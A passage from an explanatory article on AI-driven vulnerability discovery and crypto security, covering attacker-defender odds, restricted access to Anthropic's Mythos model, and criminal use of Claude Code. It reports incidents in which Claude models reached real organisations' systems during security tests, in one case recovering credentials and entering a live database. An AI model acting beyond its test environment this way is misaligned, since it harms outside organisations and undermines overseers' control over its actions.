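Here *a* is the chance that the attacker finds any particular flaw, and *d* is the chance that defenders have already repaired it. Suppose there are 20 flaws and *a* is 10%. With no repairs, the attacker has an 88% chance of success. If *d* is 80%, the attacker's chance is still 33%, and if *d* is 95%, it is about 10%.

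The formula treats every discovery as independent, which is too pessimistic if attackers and defenders use similar models. They would then tend to find the same flaws, and defenders who searched first would remove many of the ones an attacker was likely to find. But this only works if defenders finish the repairs, and the backlog of unpatched flaws is still large.

*A Mythos moment?* (2026), an independent assessment from the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, concludes that AI strengthens both attackers and defenders but that the costs are asymmetric and may favour attackers for now. The medium-term effect is expected there to depend on who has the best tools, who has the computing power to run them and what each side stands to gain. Attackers stand to gain a lot in crypto, because a successful thief gets money at once.

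The Bitcoin Red Team's experience gives some support to both views. Calle said a single prompt can now turn a simple memory error into a working attack, which used to require a highly skilled hacker. He also said that, after a basic scan of almost all of Bitcoin's open-source code, the volunteers had found most of the easy flaws. Defenders can keep that gain if they fix those flaws and scan new code before releasing it, because attackers can't search the code until it is public.

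In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months, between December 2026 and June 2027, and warned that they might release them without safeguards. If Anthropic is right, withholding direct access to Mythos will soon do less to hinder attackers. It will still hold back defenders, so the case for giving verified maintainers the model itself will get stronger.

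### Selling protection from a danger it adds to

Anthropic earns money from security products while building models that criminals can misuse. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) reports that several criminal operations relied on Claude Code in campaigns lasting weeks. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that selective access lets the two companies both limit dangerous uses and make money from their models.

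Mike Belshe, chief executive of the bitcoin custody company BitGo, complains instead that Anthropic exaggerates the danger. Anthropic had disclosed three incidents in which Claude models reached real organisations' systems during security tests, after a testing partner mistakenly left the test environments connected to the internet. Belshe replied that Anthropic was terrible at isolating its tests, excellent at marketing, or both. According to IBTimes UK's *Bitgo CEO Challenges Anthropic To Steal $6M in Bitcoin*, he put 100 bitcoin in a BitGo wallet and dared Anthropic to take it.

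The money was still there a few days later, but that proves little, since there is no sign that Anthropic tried to take it. BitGo also splits the authority to sign a payment among several keys, which makes its wallets much harder to attack than a typical phone app. Still, the danger is not just marketing, because in one of the incidents a Claude model recovered credentials and got into a live database.

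The complaint that Anthropic profits from a danger is stronger. Its models have helped criminals, and its advances push competitors to match them. But if Anthropic stopped, criminals would still have other capable models, including some that anyone can download and run without restrictions. Anthropic also gives up some sales by limiting access to Mythos, and OSS Scanner is free, although it may attract customers to Anthropic's paid services.

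A vulnerability report can be correct even if the company that sent it has a commercial motive, and a maintainer can check it without trusting that company. Anthropic's judgement about who may use the model directly is much harder to check. Anthropic decides this largely by itself, with the US government involved in the top tier, and rejected projects have to reapply or look for another model.
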